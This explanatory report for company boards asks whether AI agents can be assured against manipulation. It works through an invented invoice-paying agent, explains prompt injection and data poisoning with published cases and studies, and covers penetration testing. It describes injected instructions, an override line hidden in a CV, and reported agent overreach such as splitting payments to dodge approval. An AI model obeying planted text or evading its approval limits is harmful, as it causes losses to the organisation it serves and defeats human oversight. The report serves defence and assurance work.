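# Can boards be assured that AI systems cannot be manipulated into unsafe decisions? The evidence and its limits

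## What directors want assured, and what the words mean

An AI-supported decision is one that an AI system recommends, prepares or carries out, with or without a person's approval. In late 2025, Australia's financial regulator, APRA, examined a sample of the country's large banks, insurers and pension funds and found that they were trialling or introducing such systems to sort insurance claims, process loan applications and disrupt fraud (APRA, 2026). Boards of directors oversee this use, and a director might ask whether somebody could trick the company's AI into a decision that harms the company, and what would count as good evidence that they can't. APRA thought that boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries when they considered such matters.

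Manipulating an AI system means deliberately shaping what it reads or learns so that it serves the manipulator's aim instead of its owner's. An outsider or insider can do this without breaking into the company's systems, which is the more familiar concern. Companies look for ways in by commissioning a penetration test, an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into computer systems, followed by a report of the weaknesses found. Such a test can miss manipulation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, gives an example. An insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch on every machine and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow the deletion even when the request comes from someone outside the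 privileged IT group. The insider stole no password and broke into nothing, so a tester who looked only for ways into the network might have found no weakness. Cyber Ethos, a consultancy, suggests that directors ask how the company tests "for manipulation, not just breach".

### The purchasing agent

This report uses an invented example throughout. A company pays its suppliers using an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email, payment or database software. The agent reads the emails and invoices that suppliers send. It may pay up to £10,000 per invoice and £30,000 per day, and a person must approve any payment that would exceed either limit.

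An unsafe decision is one that causes harm the organisation has said it will not accept, such as a false payment, a data leak or dangerous advice. For the purchasing agent, the obvious cases are paying for goods nobody ordered and paying a genuine invoice into a stranger's account. The board therefore needs a written list of unacceptable harms before it can seek assurance about anything definite.

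A fraudster could cause the same false payment in several ways. One is to put a sentence in an invoice telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks and that it should update the record before paying. This is prompt injection, in which an AI system treats text as an instruction although its owner meant the system only to read it. Someone with access to the supplier list might instead alter the account numbers. This is a form of data poisoning, which means planting false or malicious material in the data that a system learns from or looks things up in. A forged invoice that would also have fooled a human clerk counts as manipulation too, because manipulation is defined by what the sender is trying to do, whatever the technique.

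### Advising, preparing, acting

How much a manipulated system can do depends on the last point at which a person exercises judgement. Some systems only advise. If the purchasing agent only advised, it might mark an invoice as genuine, and a clerk would then decide whether to pay it and make the payment herself. Other systems prepare a decision for a person to approve. A third kind acts without approval, and people learn of the decision afterwards, if at all. The purchasing agent acts on invoices up to £10,000 and prepares larger ones for approval.

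Researchers divide the scale into more levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for operating undersea machines remotely. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, has four levels. The third, in which a person approves only critical steps such as a payment above a predefined amount, describes the purchasing agent almost exactly. Three kinds are enough for a board thinking about manipulation, because the finer distinctions mostly concern how person and machine share the work.

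Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do, giving the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. In the purchasing example, a board can act without waiting for a better model. It can reduce the agent's autonomy by requiring it to ask before it pays, or restrict its tools so that it cannot pay accounts that are not on the supplier list.

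Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it first appears. Someone approving a £12,000 invoice sees what the agent shows her, so a fraudster who has shaped what the agent read has also shaped her evidence. She may also have stopped looking closely, especially if the agent has been right for eight months. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) warns of this automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably.

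Systems also move from one kind to another without anybody deciding that they should. *The hidden risk of AI agents*, a Gulf News commentary, describes a hypothetical agent that reviews purchasing requests and recommends exceptions for a person to approve. The company tests its controls with the agent in that role. Later somebody connects the agent to a new data source, or lets it approve certain exceptions itself. The test results are still accurate for the earlier system, but the board may continue to read them as if they applied to the current one.

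### Manipulation, error and overreach

Suppose an AI agent sends £7,500 of the company's money to the wrong account. It may have misread a digit, or a fraudster may have planted the account number, which is manipulation. Language models often make mistakes, and the six agencies treat inaccuracy as a separate risk from malicious exploitation.

An agent can also overstep its task with nobody steering it. Suppose managers tell the purchasing agent to clear the backlog by Friday, and it splits a £15,000 invoice into two payments of £7,500 to avoid waiting for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case, in which an agent told to maximise a system's running time might disable security updates to avoid restarts. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation is another example,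 going by the account in Thoughtworks' *Real-world lessons in agentic authority and overreach*, although some of the agents' tasks had encouraged them to look for another route. The incident is a reason to worry about agents in general, but it gives a board little evidence about whether an outsider could have steered them.

Error, manipulation and overreach each require different evidence. Error shows up in ordinary use, so a company can estimate it from a sample of ordinary invoices. If the agent misreads one invoice in a thousand, the losses will be scattered and mostly small. A manipulator looks for the one layout or wording that fails and then sends it again, so 99.9% accuracy on ordinary invoices is almost no evidence that the agent will resist him. Testing for overreach means putting the agent under pressure, with a deadline or a blocked route, and watching what it does when no attacker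 is present. Some safeguards work in all three cases. For example, a payment cap that ordinary software enforces outside the AI model stops a £40,000 payment whatever the cause. Such a cap is a deterministic safeguard, a rule that gives the same result whatever the model's output.

### What auditors mean by assurance

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim, based on evidence that someone other than the claimant can check. Accountants have developed the idea most fully, in ISAE 3000, an international standard for checks on matters other than historical financial information. Legara, in *What boards should demand from AI*, calls the standard the natural home for AI assurance but grants that AI-specific methods are still maturing.

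The standard separates several roles. One party is responsible for the matter in question, and another, which may be the same party, measures it against criteria. An independent practitioner examines the evidence and gives a conclusion, and the intended users rely on it. For the purchasing agent, management would make the claim and the board would be among the users. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, which accompanies the Australian version of the standard, lists self-interest and reviewing one's own work among the things that can compromise a practitioner's independence. A supplier that tests its own product is exposed to both, so the result it presents to the board is still a claim, even if it is accurate.

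The standard offers two grades of assurance, according to *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states the conclusion positively, as in "in our opinion, the management assertion on XYZ is reasonably stated". For limited assurance, the practitioner does fewer or different tests, or uses smaller samples, and states the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate that the assertion is materially misstated. The second wording is easy to mistake for the first. If testers tell a director that they found no way to manipulate the agent, their conclusion is of the second kind, and its value depends on how hard they looked. Limited assurance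 itself covers a wide range. AUASB puts the bottom just above a level that raises users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential", and the top just below reasonable assurance. ICAEW therefore considers it important that the report plainly describe the work done.

Neither grade of assurance is absolute, because practitioners test selectively, internal controls have inherent limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. APRA also considers checks at a single point in time poorly suited to AI models that learn, adapt and degrade.

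A practitioner also needs definite criteria to check a claim against. AUASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and it rules out vague descriptions of expectations. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners using them would reach reasonably consistent results. "Our AI is secure against manipulation" is too vague to meet this standard, because two competent testers could try different attacks, mean different things by "secure", and disagree about whether the claim is true.

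### Four claims a board might hear

Claims about the purchasing agent can promise more or less. From the strongest to the weakest:

1. Nobody can manipulate the agent into a false payment.
2. A stated attacker is unlikely to succeed in doing so.
3. Manipulation cannot cause more than a stated harm.
4. The company would notice manipulation and reverse its effects in time.

Nobody can currently support the claim that manipulation is impossible, at least for an agent built on a language model that reads other people's text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that such a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions, only text from which it predicts what comes next. The agency thinks it very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". That is a judgement about the technology, not a proof.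 But anyone who claims that manipulation is impossible has to show it, and testing cannot do so, because the claim covers every message anyone could send and testers can try only some of them. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, quotes the NCSC author as calling prompt injection a residual risk, meaning one that remains after all safeguards are in place, and that no "product or appliance" can fully remove.

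A tester can check a claim about a stated attacker, provided the claim specifies what that attacker can do. For the purchasing agent, the claim might be that a person who can email the invoice address, has no account inside the company and sends at most 200 messages in a month has less than a one in a hundred chance of obtaining even one false payment. These conditions exclude, for example, a dishonest employee, a fraudster who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox, and anyone who sends more than 200 messages in a month. The board has to judge whether it can accept the risk from the attackers the claim excludes.

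The claim that harm has a ceiling does not depend on who attacks, how cleverly, or whether the attack succeeds. If ordinary payment software enforces the two limits and the agent cannot alter them, a manipulated agent can pay out at most £30,000 a day on its own authority. But the claim covers only the harm it names. A limit on payments does not keep suppliers' prices confidential. A low chance of a successful attack does not imply a low ceiling either, because an attacker with one chance in a thousand could still empty the account if nothing capped the payments. The four claims therefore cannot be ranked strictly by strength.

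Noticing and reversing unsafe decisions is the most modest promise, but companies may find it harder to keep than they expect. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step. The company would need evidence from outside the agent's own records, such as a comparison of payments with orders and deliveries. Even if it notices the problem, its bank may be unable to recover a payment, and it cannot recall a leaked document.

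The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners nevertheless emphasise the two more modest claims. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which may rule out an agent that pays out money.

Containment and detection depend on each other more than their separate wording suggests, because a daily limit caps only what an agent can pay out in one day. Suppose the company compares payments with deliveries at the end of each month, after about twenty working days. By then, a manipulated agent that used its full allowance every day would have paid out 20 × £30,000 = £600,000 without exceeding its limits. If the company made the comparison every evening, the agent could pay out only £30,000 before the check. Both figures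 exclude any larger invoice that a person approved based on papers the agent had prepared.

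## How manipulated input becomes an unsafe decision

Suppose the purchasing agent receives the fraudster's £9,400 invoice, which appears to come from a regular supplier and contains the planted sentence about a change of bank. Before the company loses any money, the agent's software has to read the invoice, combine its text with the owner's instructions, get an output from the language model and act on it. The company has a chance to stop the attack at each of these steps, but a better chance at some than at others.

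### From invoice to payment

The agent reads text that software extracts from the invoice file, including text that a clerk would miss, such as white letters on a white background. *Beware the poisoned prompt* (Collard, 2026) describes such an invoice. The employee receives an ordinary summary of it while her AI assistant forwards financial emails to a stranger. The simplest protection is to let less text through. If the software passed on only the invoice number, order number and amount, the fraudster's sentence would never reach the model, but the company would lose much of the flexibility it bought the agent for.

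Filtering the text for signs of attack is less dependable. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Security specialists often recommend a second AI system that sorts incoming text into harmless and malicious. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), such systems usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, an honest supplier that has changed banks could send its customers the same sentence about the new bank as the fraudster did.

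The software next joins the company's instructions, the supplier's record and the text of the invoice into a prompt, which is all the text the model receives. David C traces the vulnerability to this step, where developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the model's response as if a firm boundary had separated the two. Developers can mark the invoice text as material to read, and the model's maker can train it to give priority to instructions outside the marks. Microsoft found that marking makes an injection harder to carry out. But the marks are only more text in the same prompt, so the model can still follow instructions hidden in the invoice.

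The model then continues the prompt. It may produce a recommendation for a clerk or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that ordinary software turns into an action. If the fraudster has succeeded, the model produces two tool calls, one that changes the account number and one that pays £9,400. Both are correctly formed, and the agent has permission for both. The model may also ignore the fraudster's sentence. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse. The purchasing agent may likewise refuse most attacks, but its owner cannot know in advance which wording will work.

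Ordinary software can still stop the attack at the last step, by refusing the tool call whatever the model has produced. The payment cap does not help here, because £9,400 is below the £10,000 limit and needs no human approval. David C passes on a stricter rule from an exchange between two developers on X: when a model processes somebody's text, its privileges drop to that person's. A supplier cannot alter the company's records, so an agent reading a supplier's email could not alter them either. The agent also could not pay anyone, so the rule would block legitimate payments too. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author conceded it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

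Under OpenAI's less drastic test, an attacker needs both a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the invoice is the source and the tool for changing account numbers is a sink. The company cannot do without invoices, but it could immediately take the tool away from the agent and have a clerk make such changes after phoning the supplier on a number the company already has.

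That tool puts more than one payment at risk. Once the agent has changed the account number on record, it also pays the real supplier's later invoices into the fraudster's account, even though they contain no hidden text. If the supplier bills £9,400 a week and complains after its fourth unpaid invoice, the company has lost 5 × £9,400 = £47,000, counting the hostile invoice, and the last four payments each looked routine.

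### Why the remedy for databases does not carry over

Many security engineers first thought prompt injection was a new form of SQL injection, an older problem. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. A careless programmer might write code that takes whatever a visitor types in a search box and adds it to the words "find the supplier called" to make a command. A visitor can then type a name followed by a second command, and the database will run both, which might let the visitor copy or change everything in it.

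Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats the text only as a name to look for, whatever it contains. This protects against anything a visitor could type, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A director who wants assurance that an AI system cannot be manipulated is asking for the same kind of guarantee.

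A language model has no such gap. It receives the prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, predicts the next token, adds it to the series and repeats. The company's instruction and the fraudster's sentence both enter the model as tokens. The model follows instructions because training has made it likely to continue an instruction with text that carries it out, and this applies to the fraudster's sentence too.

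David C illustrates the difference with a recruiter who instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. The software adds each candidate's CV as data. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. If the model obeys, it has treated his data as an instruction, although he never had access to the recruiter's system. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection. It can also leak data. Mint's *Why AI systems may never be secure* describes an agent that summarises a thousand-page document and finds in it an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger.

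David C suggests viewing the problem as a "confused deputy", the established term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so their owners can only make attacks less likely to succeed and less harmful when they do. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

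The NCSC's view had hardened over two years. In 2023, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Issues Cyber Warning Over AI Chatbots* reported that the agency saw no "surefire mitigations" yet, and described its scenario in which an attacker makes a bank's chatbot send him a customer's money. The agency thought then that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). That comparison now looks optimistic, because programmers had a remedy for SQL injection that worked and eventually used it. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites as a result.

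### OpenAI's forecast

OpenAI, which sells agents, reached a similar conclusion two weeks after the NCSC. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company wrote that prompt injection, much like scams and social engineering on the web, "is unlikely to ever ...". Atlas is its web browser, with an agent that can click, type and send email for the user. OpenAI's security chief had called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem" in October, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

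The company was nevertheless optimistic that it could keep reducing the risk, because it can search for attacks using full access to its own models, an understanding of its defences and a great deal of computing power, all of which outsiders lack. It used these advantages to train an automated attacker, a language model that learns from its own successes and failures. The attacker proposes a hostile text, a simulator runs the browser agent on it, and the attacker receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this feedback to revise the text, repeating the process several times before it settles on a final version.

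The automated attacker that OpenAI uses to test its Atlas agent found an attack that used an email planted in the user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent to resist the attacks that the attacker finds, and it had already released one such version to all Atlas users.

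These are good reasons to expect attacks to become rarer and more expensive. But OpenAI gave no figures for how often attacks succeeded before and after the update, so a board has little basis for judging how much it helped. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher interviewed by Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, thought that such testing catches obvious failures but leaves the underlying problem unchanged. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison with scams because scams exploit human weaknesses and prompt injection exploits a technical one. The comparison is still a useful reminder that a company should assume some attempts will succeed. It is a weaker guide to scale, because an injection that works on one company's agent may work on every other agent that runs the same model,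 while a trick that fools one clerk may fail with the next.

Later statements from both bodies put more weight on limiting the damage. In March 2026 OpenAI compared an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so it uses ordinary software to limit the refunds. OpenAI also predicted that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist social engineering better than a person, but conceded that using such a model would not always be feasible or affordable. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance by six agencies, including the NCSC, that counts prompt injection among the weaknesses agents inherit from language models. In its own summary, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC told organisations to think about what could happen if somebody manipulated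 an agent.

The NCSC issued further interim advice on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice responded to incidents in which agents had acted outside their instructions, so it bears on manipulation only indirectly. But Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency warned against relying solely on the safeguards built into models. That warning is consistent with the agency's position the previous December.

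### How strong the argument is

David C and OpenAI offer an engineering argument rather than a mathematical proof. David C points out that the guarantee that protects databases is not available for current language models, and infers that nothing equally reliable is likely to replace it. He says only that he would "argue" this. A proof would have to define a class of models and a class of attackers, and then show that some attacker defeats every model in the class.

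The inference could turn out to be wrong. Researchers might design a model that carries instructions and data through separate channels, which would make the premise false. Or training might make successful injections so rare that a company could reasonably disregard them, without ruling them out. A board would then need good evidence about a very small probability, which is hard to get when an attacker keeps trying.

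The argument also applies only to the model. It does not weaken a rule that ordinary payment software enforces, such as one that lets the agent pay only accounts on the supplier list, provided the agent cannot edit the list.

### Poisoned data and altered inputs

An attacker can poison data long before it affects a decision. Companies know how to protect the data that an agent looks up. With a supplier list, for example, they restrict who may edit it and confirm each change with the supplier.

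They have less control over the data used to train a model, because they usually buy the model from a developer who collected most of the text from the open internet. An older NCSC post cites research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who showed that an attacker could feasibly poison an extremely large model with access to only a very small part of its training data. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack in 2025 by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens, or one in 100,000, was enough to produce harmful models. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of the study, concludes that such models could compromise patient safety. The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but not that anyone has carried it out on a commercial model. Poisoning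 also complicates testing, because if a model misbehaves only when a particular supplier's name appears, testers who never use that name will miss the problem.

Some systems take no instructions from text, but an attacker can still manipulate them by altering the facts they receive. Suppose the company also uses a fraud-scoring model that adds 40 points to an invoice if the supplier's account number has changed in the last 30 days, 30 points if the amount is within 10% of the approval limit, and 20 points if the sender's address is new. The company holds any invoice that scores 60 or more. If a fraudster got an account number changed last week and bills £9,400 from a new address, his invoice scores 90 and the company holds it. If he waits until the thirty-first day after the change and bills £8,500, the invoice scores 20 and goes through, even though the model has worked as its designers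 intended. Real scoring models are more complicated and their owners keep the details secret, but a patient attacker can submit many invoices and learn from which ones the company holds.

Image models are open to a similar attack, in which many pixel changes, each too slight for a person to notice, together change the result. Models that interpret both pictures and text are also open to prompt injection. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) lists images and metadata among the places where an attacker can hide an instruction. An instruction to the purchasing agent might be hidden in a scanned invoice or a photograph of a delivery note.

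### Bad advice and the person who trusts it

A clerk has to approve any invoice above £10,000, but she relies on what the agent shows her. Suppose the fraudster attaches a forged letter from the supplier's finance director to such an invoice, and the agent's note to her reads "Bank details changed, confirmed by supplier's letter". She might have been suspicious of the letter if it had arrived in her own inbox, but she trusts the note because it appears in the company's own system. She approves the payment, and the company's records show that a person authorised it.

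Manipulated input leads to an unsafe decision when the system turns hostile text into confident advice and a person acts on it. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested the first step under controlled conditions. The researchers wrote 12 medical scenarios, such as a pregnant patient with nausea or a patient with a severe cough, and for each they chose an unsuitable treatment that the attack was meant to make the model recommend. Each scenario was a six-turn conversation. In the attacked conversations, the researchers' software added hidden instructions to the patient's message at the third turn. Some instructions were adapted to the patient's circumstances, and others cited invented studies or guidelines. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model gave an unsafe recommendation at the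 fourth turn.

They ran every scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. That made 12 × 3 × 3 = 108 attacked conversations, and they ran another 108 without the attack for comparison:

| | Unsafe advice at the fourth turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, attacked | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, attacked | 36 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, attacked | 30 of 36 |
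| All three, attacked | 102 of 108 (94.4%) |
| All three, not attacked | 4 of 108 (3.7%) |

In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69.4%), the bad advice was still there at the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety. This matters for the clerk in the example because she might naturally check the agent's note by asking the agent whether it is sure, and the answer would come from the same manipulated system.

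Lee and colleagues then tried a refined attack on three larger models, using only the scenario in which the attacker wants a pregnant patient to take thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four of five. None did so without the attack. Five runs are very few, since a model that recommended the drug only 55% of the time would still do so in all five runs about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a claim that the larger models reliably resisted this attack.

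A board should not take 94% as an estimate for its own system. The researchers altered the patient's own messages, as malicious software in a browser might, whereas the fraudster in the purchasing example can only send a document. The three runs of each scenario also resemble each other, so the 108 conversations provide less information than 108 different attacks would. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers warn that updates may change the results. No patients took part, so the study does not measure how many people would have followed the advice. It still gives directors useful evidence that models that almost always gave acceptable advice in ordinary conversations almost always gave unsafe advice once somebody had tampered with the input.

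### Cases in products that businesses use

Researchers have shown many times that prompt injection works on products in everyday use. In 2025, outside security researchers reported to OpenAI an attack on ChatGPT that began with an email resembling a routine follow-up about a staff restructuring. The email claimed that the reader's AI assistant had authority to retrieve an employee's name and address and submit them to a compliance system. The supposed compliance system was where the attacker wanted the data sent. OpenAI reports that the attack worked 50% of the time in testing when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails for information about a new employee process. It might have worked less often with a different request, or more often if the attacker had sent several differently worded emails.

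Collard describes a second case from 2025, a flaw known as EchoLeak in AI-powered office software. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that made the AI assistant send confidential documents out of the company while the user thought she was getting a summary of her inbox. She did not have to click on anything. Collard, who works for the security company KnowBe4, calls the flaw a "devastating reality" but names no company that lost documents through it. The flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVE-2025-32711) shows that somebody reported it, but is not evidence that a criminal used it.

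Neither case documents a loss, but this is only mildly reassuring for a board, because a company that discovers a false payment to a regular supplier might well assume it was a mistake.

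## What a penetration test shows and what it leaves open

If a board asks whether somebody could manipulate the purchasing agent, management may well reply with a penetration test report, since companies were buying such tests long before they had AI agents. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* compares such a test to a health check at the doctor's. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* instead compares it to a financial audit. On that view, a company's own staff should find and fix weaknesses day to day, and the outside test shows whether they do it well enough.

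### The steps of a test

NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) sets out the method that approved firms must follow when testing British government departments, public bodies and critical infrastructure. The standard is a good public description of careful work, though the purchasing agent's owner does not need a CHECK test. The American standards institute, NIST (2008), also recommends working in phases, starting with a plan that sets goals, scope, roles and limitations.

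Under CHECK, the testers and the customer first meet to agree the scope, which covers the system, the threats, the technologies and the types of test. Both technical staff and the people who own the risk must attend. For the purchasing agent, the finance director might attend and ask the testers to include a dishonest supplier among the threats. Otherwise the testers may plan only for a hacker. If the customer excludes a critical component, such as the live payment software, the testers must assess it in some other way, for example by checking whether its version has known flaws. If the customer insists on a test the testers consider inappropriate, the testers must record their advice and the customer's decision in the report.

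The two sides also agree that the testers will describe their tools in advance, will not deliberately damage the system, and will not take sensitive data off the network unless they need it for the report.

The testers then list the machines on the network, find out which accept connections, identify the programs that answer, and look for flaws in those programs. Next they try to exploit what they have found. Acting as outsiders, they try to get in or obtain somebody's login. Acting as insiders, they try to gain extra privileges or avoid being recorded in the audit log, and then to move on to other machines. Harguess and Ward (2025) point out in *Offensive Security for AI Systems* that exploitation separates weaknesses that pose a real risk from those that are largely theoretical.

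In their report, the testers grade each weakness as high, medium, low or informational, based on its technical severity, its likely effect on the customer and any safeguards already in place. They must also propose a solution for each weakness. After the customer makes the repairs, the testers should return to check them. The CHECK standard does not require this retest, so a customer who wants one should put it in the contract.

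### What a clean report claims

A clean report states that named testers used specified methods on specified components between specified dates and found no weakness, or none above a certain grade. PGI, a testing firm, says a customer may infer from a correctly scoped test that its networks and applications are configured according to good practice and have "no common or publicly known vulnerabilities" at the time of the test. The test does not rule out unpublished flaws, flaws in components outside the scope, or flaws introduced by changes the company makes the following week.

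Management might also call a report "clean" if it has no high-grade findings but six medium ones. The testers may have lowered some of those six from high because of existing safeguards. CHECK testers must explain any such reduction, so a director can ask to see the explanation.

How much a penetration test shows also depends on how thoroughly the testers looked. Claranet's *CREST Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that anyone may call a service a penetration test. One customer might get days of manual work by experts and another an automated scan, and the two reports can look much the same. Claranet sells the more thorough kind, so it has an interest in the distinction, but the CHECK standard makes a similar one. It allows automated scanning but rejects heavy reliance on it without enough interpretation of the results.

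### How the agent can still pay a false invoice

Suppose the testers examine the purchasing agent's systems and find three weaknesses. A file that all staff can read contains the agent's password for the payment software. Forty employees can edit the supplier list, although only three need to. The payment software accepts instructions from any computer on the office network without asking for a login. Each weakness could help somebody steal money without deceiving the agent's language model. The company repairs all three, and the testers return, confirm the repairs and report no remaining weaknesses.

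The next morning, the fraudster's £9,400 invoice arrives by email like any other. The AI agent obeys the sentence planted in it and pays him, using its own login and permissions. The penetration test report is still accurate, because the fraudster has not broken into anything.

The testers looked for access that somebody should not have had, but the fraudster used access that the company had deliberately given the agent. Testers know an older version of this trick, cross-site request forgery. A hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where she is logged in, such as her bank, and the request appears to come from her. CHECK requires testers of web applications to try it. Programmers can prevent it by putting a secret value in the site's forms and rejecting any request that lacks it, but prompt injection has no such remedy.

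The standard's minimum lists of tests don't mention the behaviour of AI models, but they don't rule out testing it. CHECK testers must cover "all obvious potential vulnerabilities" within the agreed scope. A tester who knew about prompt injection might well consider it obvious in an agent that reads invoices from strangers, but a director cannot assume that every tester would.

### Flaws that come and go

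An ordinary software flaw usually behaves the same way each time. If a request opens the payment software without a login, the tester can send it again and get the same result. After the repair, she sends it once more and it no longer works. Some ordinary flaws are intermittent, for instance because they depend on exact timing, but testers treat these as awkward exceptions.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an AI agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, because of randomness in the model, differences in the other text it has received, or changes in its surroundings. Suppose a hostile invoice manipulates the agent in 15% of attempts. A tester who tries it five times has a 44% chance of seeing every attempt fail (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). If the company then adds a warning to the agent's instructions and five more attempts fail, the warning may have helped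 or made no difference. Even if the warning stops that invoice every time, it may not stop a version that the fraudster has reworded.

For this reason *AI security testing*, from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guides, tells testers to report how often an attack succeeded instead of a single pass or fail. It also warns them not to dismiss a rare result that would do great harm. An attack can also succeed only partly. Harguess and Ward note that it may only make a model less accurate. For example, testers might find a way to cut ten percentage points from the share of false invoices that the company's fraud-scoring model catches. They would need the finance team's help to decide how serious that is.

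Repairs outside the model are easier to check. If the company takes away the agent's tool for changing account numbers, a tester can use the agent's login to send the command directly to the supplier database and confirm that the database refuses it. OWASP recommends testing such controls without involving the language model. It adds that nothing enforces a control that exists only in the model's instructions.

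### From access to loss

Penetration testers often stop once they have shown what access an attacker could gain. The CHECK standard requires them to describe the potential impact of each weakness on the customer, but not to complete a fraud. This is partly for safety, since completing one could send real money to a stranger. Harguess and Ward say that tests of AI systems usually use a replica or a separate test environment. In a replica of the purchasing agent, the payment software might just return "paid". The test would then not show whether the real bank would have queried the new account, whether the finance team would have noticed, or how much money would have gone by then.

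Some tests go further. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes the Bank's scheme for financial firms, in which testers imitate attackers who want to compromise a firm's important business services. Their targets include the people and processes behind those services. Customers can therefore order tests that cover business consequences, which many tests omit because the customer did not ask for them.

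### Tests that include the AI's behaviour

Testing bodies have begun to extend their methods to AI. OWASP (2025) published the first version of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025, with repeatable tests for an AI system's application, model, infrastructure and data. OWASP says conventional security testing cannot address the risks of systems that fail in non-deterministic ways.

OWASP's advice on testing agents is more specific. It divides a penetration test into four layers, which would apply to the purchasing agent as follows:

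- **Reasoning:** the testers send invoices with hidden instructions and see whether the agent adopts the fraudster's goal.
- **Tools:** they try to make the agent use a tool it should not use, or alter the amount or account number in a payment command.
- **Infrastructure:** they look for exposed passwords and badly protected interfaces, and check that the agent cannot alter its own logs.
- **Communication between agents:** they forge or change messages from other agents, if the company has connected the purchasing agent to any.

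OWASP also suggests testing the people who supervise an agent. The testers might show the clerk a manipulated £12,000 invoice marked urgent, or send her so many requests that she stops reading them closely.

Commercial testers offer similar work. Tomkiel (2026), who manages a team that sells such tests, writes in *How a Penetration Test Builds Customer Trust & Strengthens ISO 42001 Certification* that traditional approaches need updating for agents, and that testers must now understand how an agent makes decisions and which tools it can reach. SRLabs, another testing firm, offers to pursue prompt injections "until they reach a real action or a real disclosure". That is a useful standard for the purchasing agent, because a tester who only gets the model to write something odd has not shown that the company could lose money.

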